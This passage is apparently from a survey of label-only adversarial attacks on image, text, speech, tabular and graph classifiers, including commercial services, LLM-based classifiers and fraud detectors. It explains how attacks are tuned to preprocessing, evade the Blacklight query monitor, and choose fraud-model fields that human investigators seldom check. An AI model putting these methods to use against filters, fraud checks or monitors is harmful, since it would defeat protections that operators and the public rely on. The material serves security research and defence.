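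A few images, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, needed changes as small as those on ImageNet networks, about 0.0000001 on Brendel and colleagues' squared scale. Most needed between 0.001 and 0.01, or 100 to 300 times as much change per pixel value after taking square roots. If the scale is the same as in their ImageNet tests, pixel values in these images changed by 8 to 25 levels on average. They describe the noise as slightly noticeable in some images. They show five examples per model but give no success rate or query count.

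Google Cloud Vision returns several labels per image, and many of its labels mean nearly the same thing. When Brunner and colleagues tested the Biased Boundary Attack on it in *Guessing Smart*, they therefore defined success by which words appeared in the labels. To get a photograph of a person classified as a bear, they required the top label to contain "bear" and no label to contain "person", "face", "skin" or "facial expression". This took 346 queries. In a second photograph, they removed "pedestrian" and related labels with 1,000 queries. They judged both changes small enough to fool an unsuspecting viewer, although the first was still visible.

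One success proves that an attacker can fool the service on that image, but it doesn't show how often the attack works. If an attack succeeds on five randomly chosen images, the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 55%, because at that rate five successes in a row would happen 5% of the time. Hand-picked images don't support this estimate, since they may be easier or harder to attack than typical ones.

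*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* provides stronger evidence, because it tested DPAttack on randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. The paper usually uses 200 images per test but doesn't give a separate number for the commercial services. The cost of queries limited the comparison to one other attack, ADBA. The table gives untargeted success rates, with the median number of queries for successful attacks in brackets.

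| Service | ADBA, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | DPAttack, 0.05 | ADBA, 0.1 | DPAttack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (61) | 100% (23) | 99% (41) | 100% (16) |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% (26) | 100% (21) | 68% (24) | 100% (15) |
| Tencent | 33% (25) | 75% (23) | 56% (33) | 97% (17) |
| Baidu | 65% (25) | 90% (21) | 80% (24) | 99% (16) |

With 200 images, the typical sampling error is at most 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gaps at the stricter limit. ADBA's low success rates are probably due to a small query budget, since it succeeds on nearly every image in laboratory tests with thousands of queries.

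The success rates may overstate how badly the services misclassify the images, since the new label can be almost a synonym of the old one. Brunner and colleagues argue in *Guessing Smart* that such attacks are not truly adversarial when a service has many redundant labels. The limits on changes to each pixel value are also loose, at 13 and 25 levels.

### How preprocessing wastes an attack's changes

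Image networks usually need inputs of a fixed size, so a service resizes or crops each file first and may also compress it. Suppose the toy classifier accepts a third coordinate, c, which preprocessing discards. An attacker who starts from (10, 0, 10) and searches straight towards the original reaches the boundary at (3.33, 0, 3.33), a distance of 4.71. Setting c back to zero would reduce the distance to 3.33 without changing the label, but the attacker doesn't know that c is irrelevant.

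If the service rounds a and b to whole numbers, the label along the a-axis changes at 3.5, where a rounds up to 4. If the attacker changes b slightly from there, it still rounds to zero, so the attacker can't find out that raising b would help.

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) measured these effects on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, tuning every attack's settings for each kind of preprocessing. The table gives the mean ℓ2 size of the changes HopSkipJump made in untargeted attacks, first for the ordinary attack and then for a version that uses knowledge of the preprocessing. The three resizing methods reduce a 1,024 × 1,024 image to 224 × 224. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps some pixels and drops the rest, while the other two blend neighbouring pixels.

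| Preprocessing | Ordinary attack | Attack that knows the preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 × 256 to 224 × 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic resizing | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear resizing | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Bilinear resizing makes the ordinary attack's changes seven times as large. Much of this increase comes from measuring them on the larger image, where the same average change per pixel value gives an ℓ2 size 4.6 times as large. Nearest-neighbour resizing increases the size of HopSkipJump's changes by just this factor, so the average stays at about 2.4 levels per value. The attack does as well as before on the pixels that the service keeps, but it also adds noise of similar strength to the 95% that the service drops. With bilinear resizing,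 the average rises to 3.7 levels, so a viewer might notice much less difference than the sevenfold increase suggests.

More queries don't make up for not knowing the preprocessing. In targeted attacks with QEBA, the changes to the image stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries, and the ordinary attack never matched the versions that knew the preprocessing.

### Attacks that account for preprocessing

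For cropping and resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues run the attack on an image that already has the network's input size, so the service does not crop or resize it. They then compute the smallest change to the full-size original that produces the same image after preprocessing. Resizing is linear, so this step has an exact solution and takes no queries.

Rounding and JPEG compression need a different method because they allow only certain outputs. The attacker applies the same preprocessing to each probe before sending it and estimates the gradient from the change that remains. The resulting adversarial changes are even smaller than those needed for a model without preprocessing, probably because rounding can amplify a change. If a pixel value lies just below a rounding threshold, a tiny increase moves it up by a full step, which is 17 on the 0–255 scale when the service keeps only 16 values.

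To find out which preprocessing a service uses, the attacker makes a guess and tests it by finding two almost identical images with different labels, then altering both in ways that the suspected preprocessing would erase. Neither label changes if the guess is right, but at least one probably will if it is wrong, because the images are so close to the decision boundary.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on models that anyone can query through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They could check their answers against the models' published settings. They sampled ten models per experiment. An attacker needs to identify the resizing method only once per service, which took 49 queries on average for a common method and 632 for an arbitrary one.

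They conclude that getting the preprocessing right matters more than choosing a stronger attack. This holds for resizing. With nearest-neighbour resizing, even Sign-OPT, the weakest of their untargeted attacks, made changes of 5.8 when it knew the preprocessing, compared with 16.5 for the ordinary HopSkipJump. It doesn't hold for cropping, where the ordinary HopSkipJump made smaller changes (4.2) than Sign-OPT did when it knew the preprocessing (5.8).

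Real services often combine several preprocessing steps, which reduces the advantage of knowing them. In three tests of targeted QEBA with combined preprocessing, knowing all the steps made the changes to the image 20% to 46% smaller, compared with 79% smaller when the only step was nearest-neighbour resizing.

Attackers can also exploit resizing itself by constructing a large image that looks completely different after the service shrinks it. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2022) combines this technique with a label-only attack on the classifier and finds that most defences designed for the resizing step alone are ineffective.

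### Prices and rate limits

Ilyas and colleagues quoted a 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries, so 10,000 queries would cost $24. At that price, DPAttack's median of 21 queries on Google Cloud Vision would cost 5 cents, and the 1.2 million queries that the Boundary Attack needed to converge would cost $2,880. Finding an unknown resizing method would add about $1.50, which the attacker could spread over many images.

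These sums are small for someone who needs one adversarial image, but they add up for researchers. Testing one attack on 200 images with 10,000 queries each would cost up to $4,800 per service, which helps explain why tests on real services are usually small.

A rate limit makes an attack slower but no more expensive. If a service accepted one query per second, 10,000 queries would take just under three hours and 1.2 million would take about two weeks. Even without a limit, the attacker has to wait for each answer in a binary search before choosing the next query. HopSkipJump can send all the probes for one gradient estimate at once, so it spends less time waiting than an attack that sends the same number of queries one at a time.

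### When some queries cost more than others

Counting queries gives every answer equal weight. This is reasonable for a service that names animals, but not for a filter that blocks prohibited images, because each time the filter flags an image, the operator may warn the user, have a person review the account or suspend it.

For an attacker trying to get a prohibited image past the filter, every query with φ = −1 is a flagged upload. If red means "prohibited" in the toy example, five of the ten queries in the binary search from (10, 0) are flagged. Nearly half of HopSkipJump's probes would typically be flagged. Random walks can have a higher share flagged, more than 70% at the failure rate that Li and colleagues measured.

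If each query costs p and each flagged query costs a further c, an attack with q queries, f of them flagged, costs

q · p + f · c.

Suppose the price per query, p, is $0.0024 and each flagged query costs the attacker another $1 in lost accounts. An attack with 1,000 queries, 500 of them flagged, then costs about $502. An attack with five times as many queries but only 100 flagged costs $112. Ranking attacks by total queries can therefore give the wrong order for the services with the most reason to worry about them.

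### Looking for near-identical queries

Label-only attacks also leave a pattern in the queries. An attacker sends many slightly different copies of the same picture, while ordinary customers mostly send unrelated ones. An operator can store earlier queries and raise an alarm when too many new ones resemble them, whatever labels the model returns.

In the toy example, the operator could round each coordinate to one decimal place and store the result. The last three queries of the binary search, at 3.320, 3.340 and 3.330, all become (3.3, 0), so the operator sees the same entry three times. Rounding more coarsely catches more attacks but also gives more unrelated inputs the same entry.

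Blacklight, a monitoring system from 2022, stores a fingerprint of each query. The fingerprint is a set of hashes, which are short codes that match when the data behind them match. Blacklight flags an attack when the number of matching hashes exceeds a threshold. Comparing hashes is much faster than measuring the distance between a new image and every earlier one.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested Blacklight with its official ImageNet settings (a window size of 50 and a threshold of 25 matches). Attacks on a vision transformer were allowed 100 queries per image and counted as failed as soon as Blacklight detected them. The table compares these results with the paper's results for the same network without monitoring. The DPAttack row is for the standard attack with a block size chosen beforehand.

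| Attack | Success without monitoring | Success with Blacklight | Detection rate | Average queries before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 10.0% | 0% | 100% | 9 |
| RayS | 22.0% | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| ADBA | 35.5% | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| DPAttack | 44.5% | 22% | 78% | 16 |

Blacklight stopped the three older attacks on every image, usually within ten queries. DPAttack succeeded on 22% of images because it sometimes finished before Blacklight had received enough similar queries. The paper reports that a modified DPAttack avoided detection on every image.

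The test contained only attacks, so it doesn't show how often Blacklight would flag ordinary customers. Some of them have good reasons to send near-identical images, such as frames from a video or several edits of one photograph. If a monitor wrongly flagged only one in a thousand ordinary queries, a service that received a million of them a day would have 1,000 false alarms. The operator would either lose many legitimate customers by suspending accounts automatically or have to pay staff to check each alarm.

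## Label-only attacks on text and speech

An attacker can change a pixel value by a tiny amount but can only replace a word or leave it alone, so text has no equivalent of HopSkipJump's short probes. There is also no straight line between two sentences along which a binary search could find the point where the label changes. Replacing a single word can also reverse a sentence's meaning or make it ungrammatical, whereas a small change to one pixel hardly ever alters what a picture shows.

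In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi believed they were the first to study label-only attacks on text, although Lowd and Meek had attacked spam filters using only labels in 2005. Both attacks start with a text that already has the wrong label and make it more like the original.

Papers on text attacks replace ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size with two other measures. One is the share of words changed. The other is semantic similarity. An encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a list of numbers, processes both texts, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The attacker's task becomes

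maximise Sim(x, x′) subject to φ(x′) = +1,

where Sim is the semantic similarity. The attacker runs the encoder privately, so measuring similarity takes no queries.

### One sentence, step by step

Most of these attacks have three steps:

1. Replace words with randomly chosen synonyms until the label changes.
2. Put original words back for as long as the label stays wrong.
3. Look for closer substitutes for the words that remain changed.

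The synonyms come from word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Maheshwary and colleagues use embeddings adjusted to keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart, take the 50 words nearest the original, and drop those that are a different part of speech.

Suppose a toy classifier adds up the scores of the words in a review and labels the review positive if the total exceeds 2. The attacker sees only the label. "Great" and "terrific" each score 3, "clever" scores 2, "footage" and "conspiracy" each score −1, and all other words score 0.

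| Step | Text | Total (hidden) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A great film with a clever plot | 5 | Positive |
| Replace | A great footage with a clever plot | 4 | Positive |
| Replace | A great footage with a clever conspiracy | 3 | Positive |
| Replace | A big footage with a clever conspiracy | 0 | Negative |
| Restore "film" | A big film with a clever conspiracy | 1 | Negative |
| Restore "plot" | A big film with a clever plot | 2 | Negative |
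| Restore "great" | A great film with a clever plot | 5 | Positive |
| Substitute | A terrific film with a clever plot | 5 | Positive |
| Substitute | A fine film with a clever plot | 2 | Negative |

The final sentence differs from the original in one word out of seven, and most people would still call it positive. The attack takes seven queries, not counting the original text, which appears twice. The attacker learns that "terrific" failed but not how close it came to working.

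### Searching for closer substitutes

For the third step, Maheshwary and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of successful texts and combines them. It picks two parent texts, slightly favoring those most similar to the original, and builds new texts by taking each word at random from either parent. It then mutates the new texts by trying the original word at one position and, if that fails, every synonym in turn, so each mutation can take about 50 queries. The algorithm discards any text that no longer gets the wrong label.

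Restoring original words produces much of the improvement over the random replacements. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the random replacements changed 20.1% of the words, with a similarity of 0.60 to the original text. Restoring words reduced the change to 6.0% and raised the similarity to 0.80. The genetic search then reduced the change to 3.1% and raised the similarity to 0.89. The target was BERT, a language model often used as a text classifier, whose accuracy fell from 90.0% to 1.1% under the attack.

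TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both by Ye and colleagues, estimate something like a gradient by treating word replacements as movements in the embedding space, which allows small steps in different directions. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes both methods. TextHoaxer represents all the replacements as a matrix of changes to the word vectors, then uses estimated gradients to increase similarity to the original text while keeping the changes few and small. LeapAttack moves the text close to the decision boundary, estimates a gradient from random samples, and picks words that fit it, much as HopSkipJump does with images. However, the attacker can only submit real words, so each step must end at a word in the vocabulary, which may be some distance from the point the gradient suggests.

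HQA-Attack, by Liu and colleagues, uses a direction too, but gets it from the encoder instead of the target model. It first restores original words one at a time, recalculating after each restoration which word would increase the similarity most. For every word that is still changed, it then does the following:

1. Test five random synonyms on the target and keep the successful one that gives the highest similarity. This is the transition word.
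2. Take five synonyms of the transition word and measure how each would change the similarity. This takes no queries.
3. Average the directions from the transition word to these five, giving each a weight proportional to the change in similarity and reversing those that lower it.
4. Choose the synonym of the original word that lies most nearly in the resulting direction and still gives the wrong label.

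In the toy example, the attacker at "big" could use the encoder to learn that moving towards "fine" brings the sentence closer to the original, and query the model only to check the label.

### Comparing the attacks

In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared their own attack with these attacks on BERT. LBA replaces random words but checks each candidate text before sending it. It favours fluent texts that are similar to the original, and changes at positions that were often changed in earlier successes. The table gives the average share of words changed, with the similarity in brackets, for IMDB and MR, a set of film reviews averaging 20 words.

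| Attack | MR, 50 queries | MR, 150 | IMDB, 400 | IMDB, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 31.0% (0.72) | 24.1% (0.78) | 22.9% (0.82) | 18.8% (0.88) |
| TextHoaxer | 21.6% (0.79) | 15.8% (0.85) | 14.1% (0.90) | 8.8% (0.95) |
| LeapAttack | 23.6% (0.77) | 14.7% (0.87) | 19.9% (0.84) | 9.3% (0.93) |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2% (0.76) | 14.4% (0.87) | 17.9% (0.86) | 10.1% (0.93) |
| LBA | 14.0% (0.85) | 12.1% (0.87) | 4.2% (0.97) | 3.7% (0.98) |

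All five attacks have the same success rate in each column because they share the same first step, which makes random synonym replacements. The rates are 90.7% and 94.6% on MR, and 87.3% and 93.3% on IMDB. They therefore measure how often random synonyms change the label, not how well the search works.

LBA's advantage is largest when queries are scarce or the text is long. Even so, changing 3.7% of an average IMDB review means replacing eight words. HQA-Attack does much worse here than in the tests by Liu and colleagues, where it changed 3.6% of the words on IMDB with the same 1,000-query budget. Guo and colleagues count the queries used to create the starting text, which may explain part of the difference.

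Liu and colleagues also tested two commercial text services on 100 MR reviews of at least 20 words, with 350 queries per review. HQA-Attack changed 7.1% of the words on Google Cloud and 6.2% on Alibaba Cloud. TextHoaxer changed almost the same share, but its texts were less similar to the originals, scoring 0.76 on Google Cloud and 0.78 on Alibaba Cloud, compared with 0.82 and 0.83 for HQA-Attack.

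### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Making a classifier label a positive review negative proves little if the altered review also reads as negative to people. Maheshwary and colleagues asked people to classify a sample of their altered texts, and the answers matched the original labels for 96% of the IMDB reviews. Agreement is lower for short texts, where one bad substitute does more damage. When Guo and colleagues gave volunteers altered MR reviews from attacks with 100 queries, the volunteers chose the original label for 63% to 70% of them, depending on the attack. Guessing between the two classes would give 50%. Liu and colleagues report 83% to 87% on the same dataset, possibly because their attacks could use more queries to repair the text. The last two tests used only 50 reviews per attack, so differences of a few points between attacks could be due to chance.

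Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the texts from the tests with the fewest queries. It agreed with the original label for 91.5% of unaltered MR reviews, but for only 61% to 66% of altered ones. If an attack counted as successful only when GPT-4o also gave the altered text its original label, LBA's success rate on MR would fall from 90.7% to about 60%. This criterion may be too strict, since some altered texts may have fooled GPT-4o as well. But GPT-4o also rated only 28% to 38% of the altered MR reviews as fully understandable, and only 10% to 16% of the altered texts from AG, a set of news articles.

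In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) counted an attack as successful only if it changed at most 10% of the words and kept the similarity at 0.9 or higher. They tested attacks with 1,000 queries against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On SST-2, another set of short film reviews, HQA-Attack succeeded on 43.8% of texts, TextHoaxer on 36.6% and LeapAttack on 18.7%. Their method, also called OASIS, runs HQA-Attack and two other attacks in turn on the same text until one succeeds, which raised the rate only to 44.8%. On longer Yelp reviews, where the 10% limit allows more changes, OASIS succeeded on 75.1%.

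Some texts that meet these limits are still nonsense. One begins "coldly are now two signs", where "coldly" has apparently replaced "there". Another reads "warmly found in its ability to spoof both black and white stereotypes equally". A person would notice the errors at once, but the similarity score is high because the other words are unchanged.

### Starting from the original text

The random replacements in the first step cause many of these problems because they leave a badly damaged text for the later steps to repair. *LimeAttack* (2023) argues that these replacements limit both the success rate and the quality of the result, so it starts from the original text. An earlier attack, *TextHacker* (2022), still starts from a damaged text but uses label changes to learn which words matter. With 500 queries, it succeeded 10 to 13 percentage points more often than the genetic search on three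 datasets.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the original text. It looks for a small set of words that keep the label from changing. To test a set, the attacker keeps those words, replaces others at random with a placeholder, and counts how often the label stays the same. The count serves as a kind of score, like the one Ilyas and colleagues obtained from labels by adding noise to images. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the method picks "great" first and then adds "character". Finally, the attacker replaces the chosen words with synonyms. Choosing the words carefully helps only moderately. On MR, PivotAttack succeeded on 50.6% of texts against an older type of neural network, versus 46% with a random set.

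An attacker who starts from the original text may finish without finding one that fools the model. With 100 queries against BERT on MR, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of reviews and changed 5.9% of the words. In tests by Guo and colleagues with the same number of queries, LBA succeeded on 93.6% of reviews but changed 12.4% of the words.

### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a text without special training if the user asks it to name the class (zero-shot classification). An operator can also fine-tune it on labelled examples. Liang and colleagues tested both approaches with attacks limited to 100 queries. The table gives the attacks' success rates on MR for BERT and two newer language models.

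| Attack | BERT | Gemma 3, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 36.6% | 52.6% | 35.9% | 24.5% |
| TextHoaxer | 37.0% | 53.5% | 41.1% | 28.1% |
| LeapAttack | 37.6% | 60.3% | 42.0% | 28.3% |
| PivotAttack | 47.5% | 62.2% | 44.1% | 32.1% |

Replacing BERT with a newer language model did not reliably make the classifier harder to attack, but fine-tuning Qwen2.5 reduced every attack's success rate. The reduction was larger on Yahoo, a set of questions and answers with ten topics, where PivotAttack's success rate fell from 93.5% to 46.2%. On Yelp, no attack on the fine-tuned model had a success rate above 3.9%.

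Xiao and Liang worked on both *PivotAttack* and *OASIS*, but the two papers report opposite effects of fine-tuning. On SST-2, fine-tuning the classifier lowered TextHoaxer's success rate from 42.5% to 24.5% in *PivotAttack* but raised it from 11.6% to 29.2% in *OASIS*. The stricter limits on text quality in *OASIS* could explain why its zero-shot rate is so much lower despite ten times as many queries, but not why fine-tuning had the opposite effect. So it is unclear whether fine-tuning protects a classifier.

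Guo and colleagues tested two open models with seven billion parameters, LLaMA 2 and Vicuna, and a small version of GPT-4o. With 50 queries per MR review, the attacks succeeded on 89.6% of the texts for LLaMA 2, 96.6% for Vicuna and 71.7% for the GPT-4o model. LBA had to change 19.8% of the words and the other attacks about a third, so it is doubtful that many of the reviews kept their meaning. All these models are small or old compared with the strongest systems of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on those.

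### Attacks on transcripts and speaker decisions

A speech recogniser returns a transcript, while a speaker recogniser identifies the person talking or accepts or rejects a claimed identity. The attacker can compute φ from any of these outputs. With a transcript, a targeted attack succeeds if the text is the attacker's chosen command, and an untargeted one succeeds if the text changes. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021) note in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* that some commercial services, including ones from Alibaba and iFlytek, return only the final transcript.

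Sound is continuous, so small steps and binary search work again. The main difficulty is the number of coordinates. A six-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has nearly 100,000 values, and how one value affects the transcript depends on many others.

Occam, the label-only attack by Zheng and colleagues, starts with a recording that already succeeds. For a speech recogniser, a text-to-speech service can read out the command. For a speaker recogniser, the attacker needs one recording of the target speaker, for example from a public video. Occam then repeats these steps:

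1. Use binary search to move the recording towards the original until it is close to the boundary.
2. Divide the samples into groups.
3. Take one group at a time and make 30 attempts to improve it. Each attempt moves the group slightly towards the original and adds random noise. Keep the result if φ is still +1 and the recording is closer to the original.
4. After each improvement, update the variance of the noise for each sample, as in the Evolutionary Attack by Dong and colleagues.

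The Evolutionary Attack reduces the number of coordinates by using a smaller image grid. This grid does not suit a one-dimensional recording, so Occam uses groups instead.

Dividing the samples into groups makes each search smaller, but it can stop the attack from making progress. In the two-dimensional toy classifier, an attacker at (3.34, 0) who adjusts only one coordinate at a time is almost stuck. Lowering only a soon turns the label red, and raising only b moves the input further from the original, so the attacker has to change both together. Occam therefore varies the size of the groups and chooses among four ways of forming them: by position in time, at random, by similar variance, or by different variance. It more often uses the methods that have worked best.

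Zheng and colleagues report that their attack, Occam, had a 100% success rate on speech recognition services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, using about 30,000 queries per recording. It also succeeded every time on speaker recognition services from Microsoft and Jingdong, with about 10,000 queries. The speech recognition tests used only ten commands, so the true success rate could be somewhat lower. The added noise was also fairly loud in these tests, with about a fifth of the amplitude of the original sound (an average signal-to-noise ratio of 14.4 decibels).

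Untargeted attacks on speech can be much simpler. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) uses signal processing to attack both speech recognition and voice identification. In a basic attack of this kind, the attacker splits a recording into its component frequencies, deletes those quieter than some threshold, and recombines the rest. This may change the recogniser's transcript without a listener noticing the difference. A threshold of zero leaves the transcript unchanged, and a very high one leaves only silence. Binary search between them finds a threshold at which the transcript changes, typically in about ten queries. The attacker searches over one number instead of 100,000 but cannot choose the new transcript.

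### Playing the sound over the air

Occam sends audio files directly to a service, but a voice assistant receives sound distorted by a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. Occam's recordings end up very close to the decision boundary, so a small distortion can restore the original transcript. The distortion also varies between playbacks, so answers near the boundary are unreliable, as they are with randomised defences.

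Zheng and colleagues designed NI-Occam, an attack on voice assistants that sends no queries to the target. It uses the gradients of an open-source speech recogniser to blend the features of a spoken command into a piece of music. To keep the music from dominating the result, it adds strong random noise at first and gradually reduces it. The attack succeeded 52% of the time on average against Apple Siri, Microsoft Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and an iFlytek assistant. After hearing each recording once, volunteers recognised the command in only 6.4% of them, although the changes had about a third of the amplitude of the music. Because NI-Occam computes the attack entirely on the open-source recogniser, hiding the assistant's scores, or even its transcripts, would not stop it.

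## Tables, graphs, object detection and segmentation

Many classifiers take rows of a table as input instead of pictures, text or sound. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, cites work on payment systems, phishing, Twitter spam and network intrusion. Pixel values all have the same scale and an attacker can change each one freely, but one column of a table may hold euros and the next months or a category. The attacker can't edit some columns at all and must keep others consistent with each other.

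### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a lender rejects any application that scores more than 30 risk points. The hidden model adds 2 points per €1,000 borrowed, 4 per year of the loan and 3 per previous loan, and subtracts 5 if the applicant has a savings account. The attacker wants to borrow €8,000 over three years, has three previous loans and no savings account, and so scores 37.

As in an image attack, the attacker starts from an input that already succeeds, here someone else's accepted application for €2,000 over 12 months. That applicant has a savings account and no previous loans. The lender takes the number of previous loans from its own records, so the attacker has to reset it to three, its value in the original application. The modified application is still accepted, and the attacker runs a binary search between it and the original.

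| Position | Amount | Months | Savings account | Points (hidden) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with three previous loans | €2,000 | 12 | Yes | 12 | Accepted |
| Halfway to the original | €5,000 | 24 | 0.5, rounded to "no" | 27 | Accepted |
| Three-quarters of the way | €6,500 | 30 | 0.25, rounded to "no" | 32 | Rejected |
| Five-eighths of the way | €5,750 | 27 | 0.375, rounded to "no" | 29.5 | Accepted |

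The last application differs from the original by €2,250 and 9 months. The unscaled ℓ2 norm of this difference is 2,250.02, so the months barely affect it. Dividing each column by a typical spread, say €3,000 and 12 months, makes both changes 0.75. If the form also includes the monthly instalment, the attacker has to recalculate it whenever the amount or the duration changes.

Acceptance may be correct here, because a smaller, shorter loan is safer for the lender. The attack exploits an error only if the true risk stays the same, for example because the applicant lied about a field.

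### Fooling a fraud model

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and a score-based attack called ZOO to fraud detection. They tested the attacks on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications, and treated the 300 rejected ones as fraud. Each application has 20 fields, which become 61 numerical columns because each category gets its own column, set to 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. They attacked a model made of boosted decision trees.

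Their version corrects an application whenever an attack changes it. It rounds whole-number fields, replaces impossible negative values with zero, and picks the category whose column has the highest value. It also restores the fields that the attacker can't edit, such as age and credit history. Apart from the category columns, it corrects each field separately, so it wouldn't fix an instalment that no longer matches the loan.

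The unmodified attacks never succeeded. The model rejects an application when its estimated risk exceeds 0.192, but the software library that ran the attacks used a threshold of 0.5, so it stopped at applications that the model would still reject. With the correct threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time, so the failure came from a wrong φ and not from the search. An attacker who queries the real lender would avoid this error, because the lender's decision uses the correct threshold.

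Human investigators may also look at an application, and they look at some fields more than others. Cartella and colleagues therefore multiply the change to each field by a weight before measuring the total size:

weight = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv],

where h is 1 if investigators usually check the field and 0 otherwise, v is the field's importance to the model, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. With both constants at 0.5, a field with an importance of 0.9 has a weight of 0.95 if investigators check it and 0.05 if they don't. The attack therefore prefers fields that sway the model but that nobody reads. Unchecked fields with little importance get a moderate weight, since changing them hardly helps.

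The researchers assumed that investigators check 10 of the 20 fields. The table covers the 82 risky applications in the test set that the model had correctly rejected. The last three columns count changes to checked fields across all the applications.

| Attack | Impossible values without corrections | Corrections only | Corrections and weights | Uneditable fields also locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
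| Boundary Attack | 47.6% | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 87.0% | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO (uses scores) | 1.6% | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The two label-only attacks have a success rate of 100% because they start from an accepted application and keep it accepted, so the number of conspicuous changes is more informative. With all the restrictions, the Boundary Attack changes about 3 checked fields per application, HopSkipJump 5 and ZOO 2. HopSkipJump may do worst because it relies on very small probes, and rounding erases changes as small as a hundredth of a month in the loan's term. ZOO uses the model's scores to find the few fields that matter. In one case it changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the estimated risk from 0.275 to 0.127.

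Cartella and colleagues also submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a fraud detection system in production. It accepted six of them (13.6%) without a human check. With so few transactions, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 27%. This test assumed a stronger attacker, who had training data and prepared the transactions on a surrogate model.

### Decision trees have no gradient to hide

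A decision tree makes a prediction by checking a series of conditions on single columns, such as whether the amount exceeds €5,000. Small changes that cross no threshold leave the prediction the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so even an attacker who can see the whole tree can't use it to find an attack. Models that combine many trees have the same property.

The distance to a decision tree's boundary still varies gradually with direction. Suppose a tree returns "blue" only if a exceeds 2 and b exceeds 1. From (0, 0), the direction (1, 1) reaches the blue region at (2, 2), a distance of 2.83. As the direction turns towards the a-axis, the distance falls steadily to 2.24 at the corner (2, 1), then rises again. OPT, which searches for the direction with the shortest boundary distance, can follow this decrease to the corner.

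Cheng and colleagues ran OPT on two gradient-boosted tree models, which add up the outputs of many small trees. One model classified MNIST digits, and the other classified examples from HIGGS, a two-class particle-physics dataset.

| Data | Queries | Average ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.346 |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.218 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.170 |
| MNIST | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| MNIST | 11,858 | 0.558 |
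| MNIST | 32,230 | 0.551 |

On a neural network trained on MNIST, OPT's average change was still 1.01 after 126,000 queries. The trees were almost as accurate as the network on ordinary digits (98.1% versus 99.5%), but changes about half as large were enough to fool them. The HIGGS distances are harder to judge because they depend on how the columns are scaled.

HopSkipJump can have trouble at a corner, because the boundary normal changes abruptly there. In the toy tree, its first step from (2, 2) leads to (2.41, 1), at a distance of 2.61. The normal now points straight up, and the second step leads to (2, 2.36), at a distance of 3.09, which is farther than the start. The later, shorter steps overshoot less.

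HopSkipJump worked on the random forest that Chen and colleagues trained on black-and-white versions of MNIST digits. The forest classified 94.5% of ordinary digits correctly with the threshold between black and white at 0.5. Most pixel values have to change by at least 0.4 to flip, so a change with an ℓ2 size of 3 can flip at most 56 of those pixels, out of the image's 784. After 25,000 queries, HopSkipJump fooled the forest on 99% of the images with changes no larger than that.

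### Adding and removing edges in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as people and their friendships or atoms and their bonds. A graph classifier might predict whether a molecule is toxic. An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker can't change it slightly. A graph with 20 nodes has 190 possible edges.

An attacker can still search over continuous directions by giving every possible edge a number that starts at zero, and flipping the edge (adding or removing it) once its number exceeds 0.5. Flipping one edge takes a distance of 0.5, and flipping k edges takes at least 0.5√k, so the direction that succeeds at the shortest distance also flips the fewest edges. This distance varies gradually with the direction, because an edge with a larger share of the direction reaches 0.5 sooner. Sign-OPT's one-query test of a nearby direction therefore also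 works on graphs.

In a social network, an attacker usually can't delete other people's friendships but can open a new account and connect it to existing ones. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Network*, restricted an existing label-only attack on edges so that it adds new nodes and changes only their edges. They believe theirs is the first label-only attack of this kind. The restriction shrinks the search. With one new node added to a graph of 20, the attacker chooses among 20 possible edges instead of the 190 between existing nodes.

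### Object detection needs a definition of success

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and usually a score. The attacker first has to decide what counts as success, and each choice gives a different φ. Success might mean removing a pedestrian from the list, changing its class, or adding objects that aren't in the image.

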